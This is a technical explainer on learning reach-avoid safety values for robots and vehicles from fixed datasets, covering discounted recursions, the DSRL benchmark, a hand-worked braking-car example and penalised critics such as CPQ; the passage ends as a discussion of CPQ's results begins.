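# Learning reach-avoid safety values from fixed datasets

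## What a safety value is, and what changes when the data is fixed

A safety value is a number assigned to each state of a controlled system, such as a robot or an aircraft. It measures how close the system will come to failure, or how far into failure it will go, if it acts as safely as it can from that state onwards. If the value is zero or below, the system can avoid failure forever, and if it is positive, failure is unavoidable. Engineers use these values to mark out the states a system may enter, and to override a controller when its next action would lead to a state with a positive value.

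Safety values come from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, a branch of control theory. For a system with known equations of motion, this analysis finds the starting states from which a controller can keep the system safe. The classical method computes a value at every point of a grid over the state space, and the number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) puts the practical limit at six variables. In reinforcement learning, a program estimates from experience how good each action is. This allows a neural network to learn the value from sampled transitions, without a grid or equations of motion. *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning* (Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues, 2019) did this for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. Its learner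 could try an action in the simulator and observe the result. Learning from a fixed dataset of past behaviour is harder because the learner cannot run new trials.

### From the failure set to the viable set

The failure set contains the states that must never occur, such as a drone touching a wall or two cars being in the same place. A margin h(s) represents this set numerically. It is zero or negative when state s is acceptable and positive when s is a violation. For a drone that must keep at least one metre from every wall, h(s) could be one minus the distance to the nearest wall in metres. The sign is a convention, and control engineers often use the opposite one. For example, *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) gives acceptable states a margin of zero or above. Under that convention, every maximum and minimum below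 would swap places.

Suppose the drone is flying fast towards a wall and is still four metres away. Its margin is −3, so it is not yet too close. The hardest turn it can make takes it to 2.5 metres from the wall, then to 0.4, then back out to 3. The margins along that path are −3, −1.5, 0.6 and −2, and the largest is 0.6. If no other manoeuvre has a smaller maximum, the safety value of the first state is 0.6. In general, V(s) is the largest margin the system meets from s onwards when it acts to keep that maximum as small as possible.

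The viable set is the set of states with V(s) ≤ 0. The drone at four metres is outside the viable set, even though it is also well outside the failure set. V is worth computing even when h is already known, because some states that have not failed can no longer avoid failing. Control theorists call the viable set the viability kernel, and *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls it the "largest feasible region".

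A controller chooses actions, so it needs the same quantity for each action. The safety critic Q(s,a) is the worst margin ahead if the system takes action a now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. An action passes the safety check when Q(s,a) ≤ 0, and V(s) is the lowest value of Q(s,a) over all actions.

Nobody has to search whole futures to find V, because V obeys a recursion. With s′ for the state that follows s under action a:

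V(s) = max{ h(s), min over a of V(s′) }

The worst moment on a path is either the current one or a later one, and the best action is the one that makes the worst later moment least bad. Working backward along the drone's path, the value is max{0.6, −2} = 0.6 at the wall, max{−1.5, 0.6} = 0.6 one step earlier, and max{−3, 0.6} = 0.6 at the start. The critic has the same form, Q(s,a) = max{ h(s), V(s′) }.

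All this assumes deterministic dynamics. Ganai and colleagues point out that under random dynamics the recursion yields an expected worst margin, which is of little use for a strict constraint. The usual fix is to replace the margin with an indicator that is 1 in the failure set and 0 elsewhere, so that the value becomes the probability of ever failing. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) defines the viable set this way, as the states for which the lowest achievable probability of failure is zero.

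### Why the recursion needs a discount

The recursion has wrong solutions as well as the right one. For example, if the drone is hovering two metres from the wall, where h = −1, and its best action is to stay put, then s′ = s and the recursion becomes V = max{−1, V}. The correct value, −1, satisfies this equation, but so does any larger number.

Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, noted the same defect for a whole grid. In the sign used here, any constant above the largest possible margin solves the recursion at every state, and a critic that learned it would reject everything. Wrong solutions can only be too high. If the system always takes the action with the lowest value, a solution never rises along the resulting path and is never below the margin at any point on it. The solution is therefore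 at least as high as the worst margin on an achievable path, and so at least as high as the true V. Grid methods avoid the wrong solutions by starting the computation from V = h. A neural network in training has no such starting point, and if its estimate at the hovering state drifts up to 3, the next update leaves it there.

Fisac and colleagues changed the recursion to

V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{ h(s), min over a of V(s′) }

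where the discount γ is a number a little below 1. For the hovering drone this gives V = −(1 − γ) + γV, and the only solution is −1. The general reason is that the new recursion is a contraction. Take any two candidate value functions that differ by at most 10. Taking maxima and minima never enlarges a difference, so after one application the two differ by at most 10γ, after two by 10γ², and so on. Every starting guess ends up at the same single solution. Akametalu and colleagues had already obtained a contraction by discounting future margins in a different way; Ganai and colleagues report that the 2019 form can converge faster.

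The discount γ can also be read as the probability that the episode continues, an interpretation that *λ-Reachability* (2026) repeats. With probability 1 − γ, the episode ends now and only the present margin counts. As γ approaches 1, the solution approaches the undiscounted V. For γ below 1, the boundary of the approved set is somewhat off the true one, but researchers still accept this error. Rao and colleagues, including Fisac, gave the same justification for the discount in October 2026.

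### Adding a goal

A robot can usually stay safe by never moving. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, made this observation to motivate a second kind of value, which also takes account of whether the system gets anywhere. Let g(s) be a margin for the goal, with g(s) ≤ 0 inside it. (Hsu and colleagues write l for the goal and g for failure.) For each future moment, take the larger of two numbers: the goal margin at that moment, and the worst failure margin met up to then. The reach-avoid value is the smallest result over all moments and all ways of acting. It is at or below zero exactly when the system can reach the goal without entering the failure set on the way. Its recursion is

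V(s) = max{ h(s), min{ g(s), min over a of V(s′) } }

and the discounted form is

V(s) = (1 − γ) max{ g(s), h(s) } + γ max{ h(s), min{ g(s), min over a of V(s′) } }

Here the discount prevents a worse mistake. Suppose the drone hovers forever five metres from its goal, so that g = 5 and h = −1. The undiscounted recursion is then V = max{−1, min{5, V}}, which every number from −1 to 5 satisfies. The true value is 5, since the drone never arrives, but a learner that settled on −1 would wrongly predict that the drone reaches its goal. With the discount, 5 is the only solution. Hsu and colleagues also prove that, for any γ below 1, the states approved by the discounted reach-avoid value lie inside the true reach-avoid set, a guarantee that the discounted safety value lacks.

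The reach-avoid set can differ from the overlap of the viable set and the set of states that can reach the goal. Hsu and colleagues give two reasons. From some states in the overlap, the system can reach the goal or stay safe, but no single course of action does both. From some states outside it, the system cannot stay safe forever but can reach the goal before it becomes unsafe. The reach-avoid set includes these states because it puts no condition on what happens after the system reaches the goal. Whoever defines the goal therefore has to choose one where it is acceptable for the system to end up.

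### A worst margin against a total cost

Much of the work under the name of safe reinforcement learning uses another definition of safety. In a constrained Markov decision process, the standard formal model, each step carries a reward and a cost. The cost is zero at acceptable states and positive at violations, for example max(h(s), 0). The learner maximises the expected total reward while keeping the expected total cost below a limit κ:

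maximise E[ sum of rewards ] subject to E[ sum of costs ] ≤ κ

Both the sum and the expectation allow violations. If κ is 5, a policy can make eight passes at 0.4 metres in every flight, since each pass has a cost of 0.6 and the total is 4.8. A policy can also complete nine flights with zero cost and incur a cost of 50 on the tenth, since the average is still 5. A state-wise constraint, which requires h(s) ≤ 0 at every step, forbids both. Wang and Zhang point out that a limit on cumulative violations does not guarantee safety throughout any one trajectory, and Rao and colleagues point out that it gives only probabilistic safety.

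Keeping the sum and setting κ to zero would mathematically forbid every violation, but it works poorly with a learned estimate. As Zheng and colleagues explain, costs are never negative, so the sum meets the constraint only when it is exactly zero, and a network's estimate almost never is. The developer must then pick a small tolerance, and the approved region depends on that choice. A worst margin, by contrast, can be well below zero, so a state deep inside the viable set is still approved despite a moderate error. Only states near the boundary can be misclassified by such an error.

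In some states no policy can satisfy the state-wise constraint, so an algorithm needs a separate rule for them. Zheng and colleagues have their policy minimise the violation there and ignore reward. They also concede that strict constraints make a learner more conservative. Under random dynamics, zero violation may be impossible from almost every state, and a designer who accepts no risk of failure could then approve almost none of them. A cost limit is easier to satisfy but harder to choose. Ganai and colleagues note that setting a sensible κ takes tuning or prior knowledge of the environment.

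### Learning from records alone

A program that learns by trial and error chooses actions and corrects itself based on the results. Training a safety critic this way means approaching failure, and often failing, until the critic has learned where the boundary lies. In a simulator, this takes only computing time. On a real robot, as Wang and Zhang write, exploratory actions can cause physical damage or irreversible failure, and no hospital would let a program learn by experiment which doses are lethal. Some systems have no simulator that is accurate enough, but many have records, so researchers train the critic offline on a dataset of transitions. Each transition contains a state, the action taken, the state that followed, and whether anything went wrong. The behaviour policy is whatever chose those actions, such as a human operator, an older controller or a mixture of several.

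First, a learner with a fixed dataset cannot try actions whose values are uncertain. This matters because of the minimum in the recursion. To compute it, the training program evaluates the network at all the actions available in s′, including ones that nobody took. The network's estimates for those actions are extrapolated, too high in some cases and too low in others. The minimum selects the lowest estimate, so the errors do not cancel. The most optimistic estimate goes into V(s′), and from there into the value of every state that leads to s′. For this reason, Zheng and colleagues warn of severe underestimation of the risk. A learner with access to the system would try the action with the lowest estimate and record the bad result, but a fixed dataset has no such result to correct the estimate.

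One remedy is to take the minimum only over actions that the behaviour policy might have taken, for instance by expectile regression, an asymmetric least-squares fit weighted towards the lowest recorded risks. The value then measures whether the system can avoid failure using only actions that the behaviour policy at least sometimes took. If no pilot in the record tried the one manoeuvre that would save the aircraft, the critic rejects the state before it, even though that state is viable.

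The second loss is the chance to see the critic's mistakes before it goes into use. Crashes during online training also serve as a running test of the critic. Offline, developers can check the critic against a held-back part of the dataset, but that part comes from the same behaviour policy and has the same gaps. A critic can agree with every held-back trajectory and still be wrong about the region the new controller will enter. The new controller will steer differently, since it is usually trained to improve on the recorded behaviour. Small problems with known equations are an exception, because engineers can compute the true viable set and compare the critic with it. Wang and Zhang do this for the Dubins car, a textbook vehicle that moves at constant speed and can only steer.

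### False alarms and unsafe approvals

A critic can make two kinds of error. It can reject a safe state or action (a false alarm), or accept one from which the system can no longer avoid failure (an unsafe approval).

A false alarm reduces performance because the system brakes, turns back or stands still unnecessarily. If the critic rejects every option, the controller may abandon its task. An unsafe approval does as much harm as the failure it allows. It also tends to come without warning, because the approved state may look ordinary, like the drone at four metres.

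Wrongly approving an unsafe action does more harm in the recursion than wrongly rejecting a safe one, because one approved action is enough to approve a state. If a state offers a hundred actions, all unsafe, and the critic wrongly approves one, the recursion approves that state and every earlier state from which the system can reach it. A false alarm spreads backwards only when the critic rejects all the safe actions in a state. An offline critic with many unrecorded actions to choose from therefore drifts towards unsafe approvals unless it is corrected. Designers counter this by making the critic more cautious, which causes more false alarms.

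The same errors can look minor or severe depending on the denominator. Suppose 100 of 10,000 states are doomed, and a critic misclassifies 5 per cent of the doomed states and 5 per cent of the safe ones. It approves 5 doomed states and rejects 495 safe ones. Only about one in 1,900 of the 9,410 approved states is doomed, but 84 per cent of the 590 rejected states are safe. For a system in a doomed state, the relevant figure is the one-in-twenty chance that the critic approves that state.

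The term "false positive" is easy to misread in this literature. For a smoke detector, the positive is the danger, so a false positive is a false alarm. Some safety papers instead count safe states as positives. Wang and Zhang, for instance, label a transition positive when it involves no violation and ends in a state they still consider viable. A false positive is then something unsafe that was approved as safe, which is the dangerous error. A reader who assumes the everyday meaning will draw the opposite conclusion from a table of results.

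### The DSRL benchmark

Methods for this problem are mostly compared on DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), which Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It holds more than 75,000 recorded trajectories for 38 simulated tasks in three families. Safety-Gymnasium supplies 21 of them. In 16, a point robot or a small car must reach goals, press buttons, push objects or circle, and the other five are velocity tasks for walking and swimming bodies. Bullet-Safety-Gym supplies eight running and circling tasks for a ball, a car, a drone and a four-legged "ant", with shorter episodes. The other nine are road-driving tasks in the simulator MetaDrive.

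To collect the data, Liu and colleagues trained policies with several safe-learning algorithms under different cost limits, pooled the trajectories, and removed some of those with nearly the same total reward and total cost. The DSRL datasets therefore contain both careful and reckless behaviour. Few real logs do, because operators avoid reckless behaviour. A critic that does well on DSRL has therefore been trained on data that covers danger better than most applications' data could.

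Two scores summarise a trained policy. Normalised reward places its total reward on a scale from the lowest to the highest recorded for the task:

(R − lowest R) / (highest R − lowest R)

The formula in the paper multiplies this by 100, but the tables there and in later papers omit the factor, so 1 matches the best recorded trajectory. Scores can fall below 0 or above 1. Normalised cost is the policy's total cost divided by the limit κ, with a small constant added to both so that the division works when the limit is zero. A score of 1 therefore means that the policy has used the whole permitted cost, and even a score of 0.9 does not mean zero violations. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, the sequence model CDT scores 0.91 on the task AntVel and counts as safe. Their limit for Safety-Gymnasium is 10, so CDT's average cost on AntVel is about 9 per episode.

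Because κ is in the denominator, normalised costs from different papers are comparable only if the limits are the same. Plain imitation of all the recorded data scores 1.38 on CarButton1 in Liu and colleagues' table, which averages over three limits, and 6.19 in Zheng and colleagues'. Plain imitation doesn't take the limit into account, so most of that gap presumably comes from the difference in limits. Many later papers use Zheng and colleagues' stricter limits of 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the other two families, among them *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026). Although that paper trains with state-wise safety information, it notes that DSRL's criterion limits the average cost of an episode and does not show that a policy meets the constraint in every state. Its averages come from three training runs of 20 episodes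 each. Even if all 60 episodes were free of violations, a failure rate of nearly 5 per cent per episode would be within the 95 per cent confidence bound.

DSRL also scores only the policy, not the critic. The critic's false alarms show up only as lost reward, and its unsafe approvals only as cost, and then only in places the policy visits. The scores can still hint at critic errors. CPQ, a method that learns a critic for total cost and treats unrecorded actions as unsafe, reaches a normalised cost of 12.51 on CarButton2 in Liu and colleagues' table. On the MetaDrive tasks it averages a cost of 0.05 with a reward of −0.06, so it hardly drives. Liu and colleagues trace such swings to errors in the estimated cost, which make the policy unsafe when the estimate is too low and overly cautious when it is too high.

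The simplest baseline has no critic and imitates only the trajectories that stayed within the cost limit. On Safety-Gymnasium, it gets an average reward of 0.27 and a cost of 0.60, compared with 0.34 and 2.30 for imitating all trajectories. Its cost is also within the limit on Bullet-Safety-Gym, at 0.84, but exceeds it on MetaDrive, at 1.2. A learned safety value has to outperform this baseline to be worth using.

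## A braking car worked by hand: what missing data does to the verdict

For a toy car driving towards a wall, we can work out the true safety values by hand and trace each of a critic's wrong verdicts to its cause.

The state is (d, v), where d is the distance to the wall in metres and v is the speed in metres per step. At each step the car either brakes, which lowers v by 1 (a stationary car stays stationary), or coasts, which keeps v. Then d falls by the new v. The car fails and the episode ends when d ≤ 0. The margin is h = 0.5 − d, so it is −0.5 one metre from the wall and 0.5 at the wall.

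At (2,2), braking cuts the speed to 1 and takes the car to (1,1). Braking again stops it at (1,0), with a worst margin of −0.5. Coasting at (2,2) takes the car to the wall, where the margin is 0.5. So V(2,2) = −0.5, and the car is safe only if it brakes. At (1,2), the car hits the wall even if it brakes, because its speed is still 1, and coasting takes it a metre past the wall. V(1,2) is therefore 0.5 and the car crashes whatever the driver does, even though its current margin is the same as that of a car parked one metre from the wall.

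| State (d, v) | h | Q if braking | Q if coasting | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| (2,1) | −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| (3,1) | −2.5 | −2.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| (4,1) | −3.5 | −3.5 | −2.5 | −3.5 |
| (1,2) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| (2,2) | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| (3,2) | −2.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| (4,2) | −3.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 |

Five of the 16 actions are unsafe. The least obvious is coasting at (3,2), which takes the car to the doomed state (1,2), a metre short of the wall with a negative margin.

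### One missing record, three critics

Suppose a log contains all these transitions except braking at (2,2). A critic that uses only recorded actions can then evaluate only coasting at (2,2), so it computes V(2,2) = 0.5 and rejects a safe state.

Another critic fills the gap by averaging the values for braking at the same speed one metre nearer the wall (0.5) and one metre further away (−1.5). This gives −0.5, the correct value. A more cautious critic adds a penalty of 1 to this estimate because the action is unrecorded. It gets 0.5 and raises the same false alarm as the critic that uses only recorded actions.

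If that record is restored and braking at (1,2) is removed instead, the critic limited to recorded actions computes V(1,2) = 1.5 from coasting and correctly rejects the state. The averaging critic has only one neighbour to average, (2,2), because there is no road on the other side. It copies the −0.5 from there and wrongly approves the state. Adding the penalty of 1 raises this to 0.5, so the critic correctly rejects the state.

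| Critic | V(2,2) with braking there missing | V(1,2) with braking there missing |
|---|---|---|
| True value | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Recorded actions only | 0.5 (false alarm) | 1.5 (correct) |
| Estimate from neighbours | −0.5 (correct) | −0.5 (unsafe approval) |
| Estimate plus a penalty of 1 | 0.5 (false alarm) | 0.5 (correct) |

The estimate from the neighbours is −0.5 for both states. Any penalty above 0.5 rejects both and any smaller penalty approves both, so no fixed penalty classifies both correctly.

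### How each error reaches earlier states

The optimistic estimate at (1,2) also corrupts the verdict on an action that is in the log. The log shows a car coasting at (3,2) and arriving at (1,2), and the critic computes

Q((3,2), coast) = max{ −2.5, −0.5 } = −0.5

and approves. The true value is 0.5. The record itself is accurate, and the error comes entirely from an action that nobody took one step later. A controller that always picked the lowest value would still brake at (3,2), where braking scores −1.5. But most controllers use a critic as a filter and choose the fastest action that passes, and such a controller would coast and then hit the wall.

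With braking missing at (2,2), the critic limited to recorded actions gives coasting at (4,2) a value of 0.5 instead of −0.5. The log also includes braking at (4,2), so that state stays approved and the car loses only the harmless option of coasting there. The missing data does more damage when the log is less varied. Suppose the drivers at speed 2 always coasted from six metres to four and from four to two, and braked there. Using only recorded actions, the values of (6,2), (4,2) and (2,2) are all −0.5. Remove the braking at (2,2), leaving only a driver who coasted on into the wall, and all three become 0.5. The critic now rejects a car that is six metres from the wall and could stop within one. Wang and Zhang's method shrinks an approved set in rounds and never restores a state, so they guard against wrong removals.

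A false alarm can also cause a crash directly. If the car is already at (2,2) and its policy may take only recorded actions, it coasts into the wall, because the data doesn't include braking, the only action that would have prevented the crash.

### The size of the penalty

Real logs tend to lack data for whole regions of the state space. Suppose the recorded drivers never exceeded speed 1 within four metres of the wall, so all eight actions at speed 2 are missing. Suppose also that the critic estimates the value of each missing action as the present margin h(s), the most optimistic value possible, and adds a penalty λ. It then classifies both actions at distance d as safe whenever 0.5 − d + λ ≤ 0. Only four of the eight are actually safe: braking at two and three metres, and either action at four.

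| Penalty λ | Distances approved at speed 2 | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 4 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| 1 | 2 to 4 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| 2 | 3 and 4 | 1 of 4 (25%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| 3 | 4 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| 4 | none | 0 of 4 (0%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |

No penalty brings both error rates to zero. The critic rates braking and coasting the same at each distance, but at two and three metres only braking is safe. Changing λ reduces one kind of error while increasing the other. Reducing both at once requires information that distinguishes the two actions.

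The best λ depends on how bad an unsafe approval is compared with a false alarm. If it is ten times as bad, λ = 3 is the best of the five. If they are equally bad, λ = 1, 2 and 3 are tied. A developer with only the log cannot make this comparison, because the last two columns require the true values of actions that the log does not contain.

### Two worlds, one dataset

A better algorithm would not solve the problem, because the log without braking at (2,2) could have come from either of two roads. On the dry road, braking works as described. The other road has a patch of oil two metres from the wall, where a car braking at speed 2 skids on at full speed but a car braking at speed 1 stops normally. The roads differ only in what happens when a car brakes at (2,2), and no car in the log does that, so both roads produce the same log.

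Braking at (2,2) has the value −0.5 on the dry road and 0.5 on the oily one, so the correct verdicts are opposite. A deterministic algorithm that receives only the log must return the same verdict for both roads, so it is wrong on one of them. A randomized algorithm that approves with probability p errs with probability 1 − p on the dry road and p on the oily one. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is one half or more. Adding records of other actions would not change this, however many there were.

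In this example one action is missing from the data. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) proves a related result for actions that appear too rarely in the log. In its construction, the first action sets the probability of ending up in a rewarding state rather than a worthless one, and the agent can never leave either state. The possible worlds differ in these probabilities, and the dataset contains each first action a fixed number of times. For any algorithm, there is a world and a dataset for which the expected loss is at least a constant multiple of the uncertainty that the data leaves along the best policy's path.

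### What an extra assumption buys

To choose between the two roads, the algorithm needs something that is not in the log, such as an assumption that Q is smooth. Suppose an engineer assumes that, for a given action and speed, Q changes by at most 1 per metre. The log gives braking at (3,2) a value of −1.5, so braking at (2,2) can be at most −0.5, and the critic can approve it. The assumption excludes the oily road, where the value would jump by 2 within one metre. If the engineer allows a change of 2 per metre, the bound becomes 0.5 and the critic must reject braking at (2,2). The verdict now depends on a constant that the log cannot confirm, at least not for braking at (2,2).

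The general version of Jin and colleagues' algorithm makes an assumption of this type. It assumes that every update of the value function stays within a bounded class of functions defined by a kernel, which measures how similar two state-action pairs are. An action then gets a small penalty if it resembles many recorded ones and a large penalty if it resembles none.

Using a dynamics model requires a stronger assumption. In all seven of the log's other cases of a moving car braking, the speed fell by 1. A model fitted to these predicts that braking at (2,2) leads to (1,1), whose value the log does supply, and the critic recovers −0.5 exactly. On the oily road, the model makes the same prediction, but the pattern fails at (2,2), and only there, so the car crashes.

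Engineers may also know from other sources that a recovery action works. If they have tested the brakes on this surface and found that a car at speed 2 stops within one metre, every state at speed 2 with d ≥ 2 is viable, whatever the log contains. Such knowledge can only add approvals, which are as reliable as the test. It cannot show that a state is lost, because an untested manoeuvre might still save the car.

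### When outcomes depend on chance

So far one record has been enough to settle what an action does, but on a wet road the same braking may work 99 times and fail the hundredth. Suppose the log has n cases of braking at (2,2), all safe. If the true probability of failure is p, the chance that all n are safe is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for p is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, p is close to 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule for n above 30 to surgeons reporting operations without any deaths or complications. With 300 safe cases the limit is 1 per cent, and with 3,000 it is 0.1 per cent.

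The n in this formula counts records of one action in one state. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule also works for subgroups of patients, as long as n is the size of the subgroup. A log with 10,000 clean cases of braking might include only three at (2,2). That is too few for the approximation, and the exact formula gives a limit of 63 per cent.

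The risk also adds up over a drive. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of failure, the chance of failing within 20 steps is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. To keep the limit for all 20 steps below 1 per cent, each step needs a limit of about 0.05 per cent, which requires about 6,000 clean records for every state and action on the route. This calculation assumes that 20 separate 95 per cent limits all hold at once. For them to hold jointly with 95 per cent confidence, each must be computed at 99.75 per cent. The rule then becomes 6/n, which doubles the number of records needed.

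However, the calculation assumes that the risk is at its upper limit at all 20 steps, which is unlikely. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that cautious 95 per cent limits can backfire when used in further calculations, and recommend using the whole probability distribution along with prior knowledge. Counting whole drives also avoids the problem. If 300 complete drives ended without a crash, the risk per drive is at most about 1 per cent, however many steps each had. But this limit applies only to drivers who behave like the recorded ones, and a new controller will behave differently.

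### Logs without failures, and logs with little else

Careful operators produce logs with no failures. In a deterministic world, a critic that uses only recorded actions rates every state in such a log as safe, and this is correct if the recordings run long enough, because every car survived. All the errors then concern what lies outside the log. The critic has no examples of unsafe actions to learn from, and a strong penalty makes it rate anything unrecorded as unsafe.

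When a drug trial reports no adverse events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied and for how long. The length of observation matters for the car as well. Suppose a recording ends after the car coasts from (3,2) to (1,2). The worst margin in the recording is −0.5, so a critic that assumes the danger ends with the recording approves the actions in both states, even though one more step would have shown the crash.

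Accident archives have the opposite gap. Suppose a log contains only cars that coasted at speed 2 until they hit the wall. A critic limited to recorded actions then assigns a positive value to every state at speed 2, even a kilometre from the wall, because no recorded car ever braked. Averages are misleading too, because in an archive that keeps only crashes, an action that fails once in 1,000 attempts appears to fail every time. The careful log still shows which behaviour works, and the archive shows where the failures are, but near the boundary of the viable set a critic needs both outcomes from similar states.

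### Coverage in the theory of offline learning

The theory of offline reinforcement learning expresses these gaps as a ratio. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, define the concentrability coefficient of a policy π as the smallest number C for which

d^π(s,a) / μ(s,a) ≤ C for every state s and action a

Here d^π(s,a) is the share of its time that the policy spends taking action a in state s, with later steps counting for less, and μ(s,a) is the share of records in the data that contain that state-action pair. If a driving plan spends 5 per cent of its time braking at (2,2) and one record in 10,000 contains this pair, C is at least 500. If no record could contain it, C is infinite.

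Their main guarantee concerns the best policy, whose coefficient they write C\*. Given N recorded transitions in a problem with S states and a discount γ, their algorithm returns a policy whose expected total discounted reward falls short of the best by at most the order of

√( S C\* / ((1 − γ)⁵ N) )

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. If the data covers the best policy 100 times more thinly, the same guarantee takes 100 times as many records. The algorithm does not need to know C\*. It only has to be pessimistic, which here means subtracting a penalty from the estimated value of each action that shrinks with the square root of the number of times the action was recorded. (For a safety value, where low is good, the penalty is added.)

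Without pessimism, the guarantees require data that covers every policy under consideration, according to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), while a pessimistic algorithm can do nearly as well as any single policy that the data covers well. Rashidinejad and colleagues show why with a bandit, a problem with only one state. The best action always gives a reward of 0.5, and the others give 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If a poor action appears in the log only once and happened to give 1, choosing the action with the highest average reward selects it. They prove that this rule can lose nearly 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when over 90 per cent of the records show the best action. A safety critic makes the same mistake when it rates a dangerous manoeuvre as safe because the one driver who tried it was lucky.

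Jin and colleagues call this effect spurious correlation and prove that a valid penalty eliminates it. The remaining error is at most twice the sum of the penalties along the best policy's path, so thin data elsewhere does no harm. They call this error intrinsic uncertainty, and no algorithm can remove it. The missing braking record at (2,2) is an example, because the only safe path runs through that gap.

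Theory also gives only limited guidance on how large the penalty should be. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that in bandits no single setting of their penalty is best for both C\* = 1.5 and C\* = 6. A very large penalty makes the algorithm imitate the most frequent action, which is ideal for expert data but fails when the best action is a minority in the log. They show that this conflict disappears in problems with several states but only one decision, and they conjecture the same for longer sequences of decisions.

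These theorems are about total reward. To apply them to safety, one can give the car a reward of 1 for every step before it hits the wall, so that the shortfall measures lost survival time. The resulting guarantee is an average over starting states, so it doesn't certify that any particular state is safe, as V(s) ≤ 0 would. The guarantee also compares the learned policy only with policies that the log covers. If every recorded driver coasted into the wall, the learned policy can do the same and still satisfy the guarantee.

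## Treating the unrecorded as unsafe: penalised critics and conservative barrier functions

The penalties in Rashidinejad and colleagues' theory depend on how often each action appears in each state in the log. A robot's log contains continuous positions and speeds, so almost no state-action pair occurs twice and the counts are of little use. Methods for such logs train a neural network and add a term to its loss that worsens its estimates for unrecorded actions.

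### A penalty in the loss

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a term of this kind that many later methods copy. Their critic estimates total reward, so high values are good and the dangerous error is an estimate that is too high. As *Beyond Shallow Behavior* (2025), a paper on teams of cooperating agents, writes it, the loss is

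squared error of the recursion + α × (average Q of sampled actions − average Q of recorded actions)

The sampled actions can be random. Training lowers Q for actions that appear more often in the samples than in the log, and raises it for the others. If the critic is a table with one entry per state and action, setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows that each entry settles (α/2)(μ/β − 1) below its usual target, where μ is the action's share of the samples and β its share of the records in that state. Suppose drivers braked in 90 per cent of a state's records and coasted in 10 per cent, and each action makes up half the samples. The entry for coasting then settles 2α below its target, and the entry for braking about 0.2α above. An action with no records has no squared error to counter the penalty, so its table entry would fall without limit. In a network, the fall stops only because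 the network tends to give similar inputs similar outputs.

For a safety critic, the sign of the penalty is reversed, so it raises the values of unrecorded actions. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) apply this conservative approach to a robot that still learns by trial and error. They use a conservative estimate of each state's safety to restrict the policy as it explores, and they prove an upper bound on the probability of catastrophic failure at every training iteration. They also describe a trade-off between safety and how fast the policy improves.

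### Constraints penalised Q-learning

*Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2021) introduced CPQ, which needs no new trials. This is the method with the erratic DSRL scores mentioned earlier. It defines safety by total cost, with a cost critic Q_c and a limit κ.

Xu and colleagues start from a simpler design that keeps the total cost below κ and also keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour. The two demands can conflict. If half the recorded drivers were reckless, a policy that matches the record is reckless too. Deleting the reckless trajectories removes the conflict, but it also removes high-reward stretches that a policy could have combined safely with careful ones. CPQ therefore drops the demand for closeness and trains the cost critic to treat unrecorded actions as expensive:

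minimise over Q_c: E[ (Q_c(s,a) − c − γ Q_c(s′,a′))² ] − α E[ Q_c(s,ν) ]

Here c is the recorded cost, a′ is the action the current policy would take in s′, and ν stands for actions not recorded in state s. The first part is the ordinary recursion for total cost. The second raises the estimated cost of unrecorded actions, and α sets how strongly.

Xu and colleagues find ν by training a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each recorded action, given its state, into a small random code and then reconstructs it. Training keeps the codes of recorded actions close to a standard normal distribution. During critic training, the program draws several actions from the current policy, encodes them, and treats any whose code is further than a threshold d from the standard normal as unrecorded. If all of them count as recorded, the penalty for that state is zero. Conservative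 Q-learning has no such test, and Xu and colleagues argue that copying that method directly would raise the cost of every action the policy proposes, including well-recorded ones.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty distorts the cost critic. The inflated costs spread to recorded actions near the edge of the data, and weighing reward against this critic worked badly in their early experiments. They therefore use it only to decide which reward estimates to set to zero. The reward critic's training target multiplies the estimated reward from the next state by 1 if Q_c is at most κ and by 0 otherwise, and the policy maximises estimated reward multiplied by the same factor. Zero is a pessimistic value because they assume that rewards are never negative.

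### One penalty, two opposite failures

Zheng and colleagues ran CPQ on 26 DSRL tasks under their strict cost limits. A normalised cost above 1 exceeds the limit.

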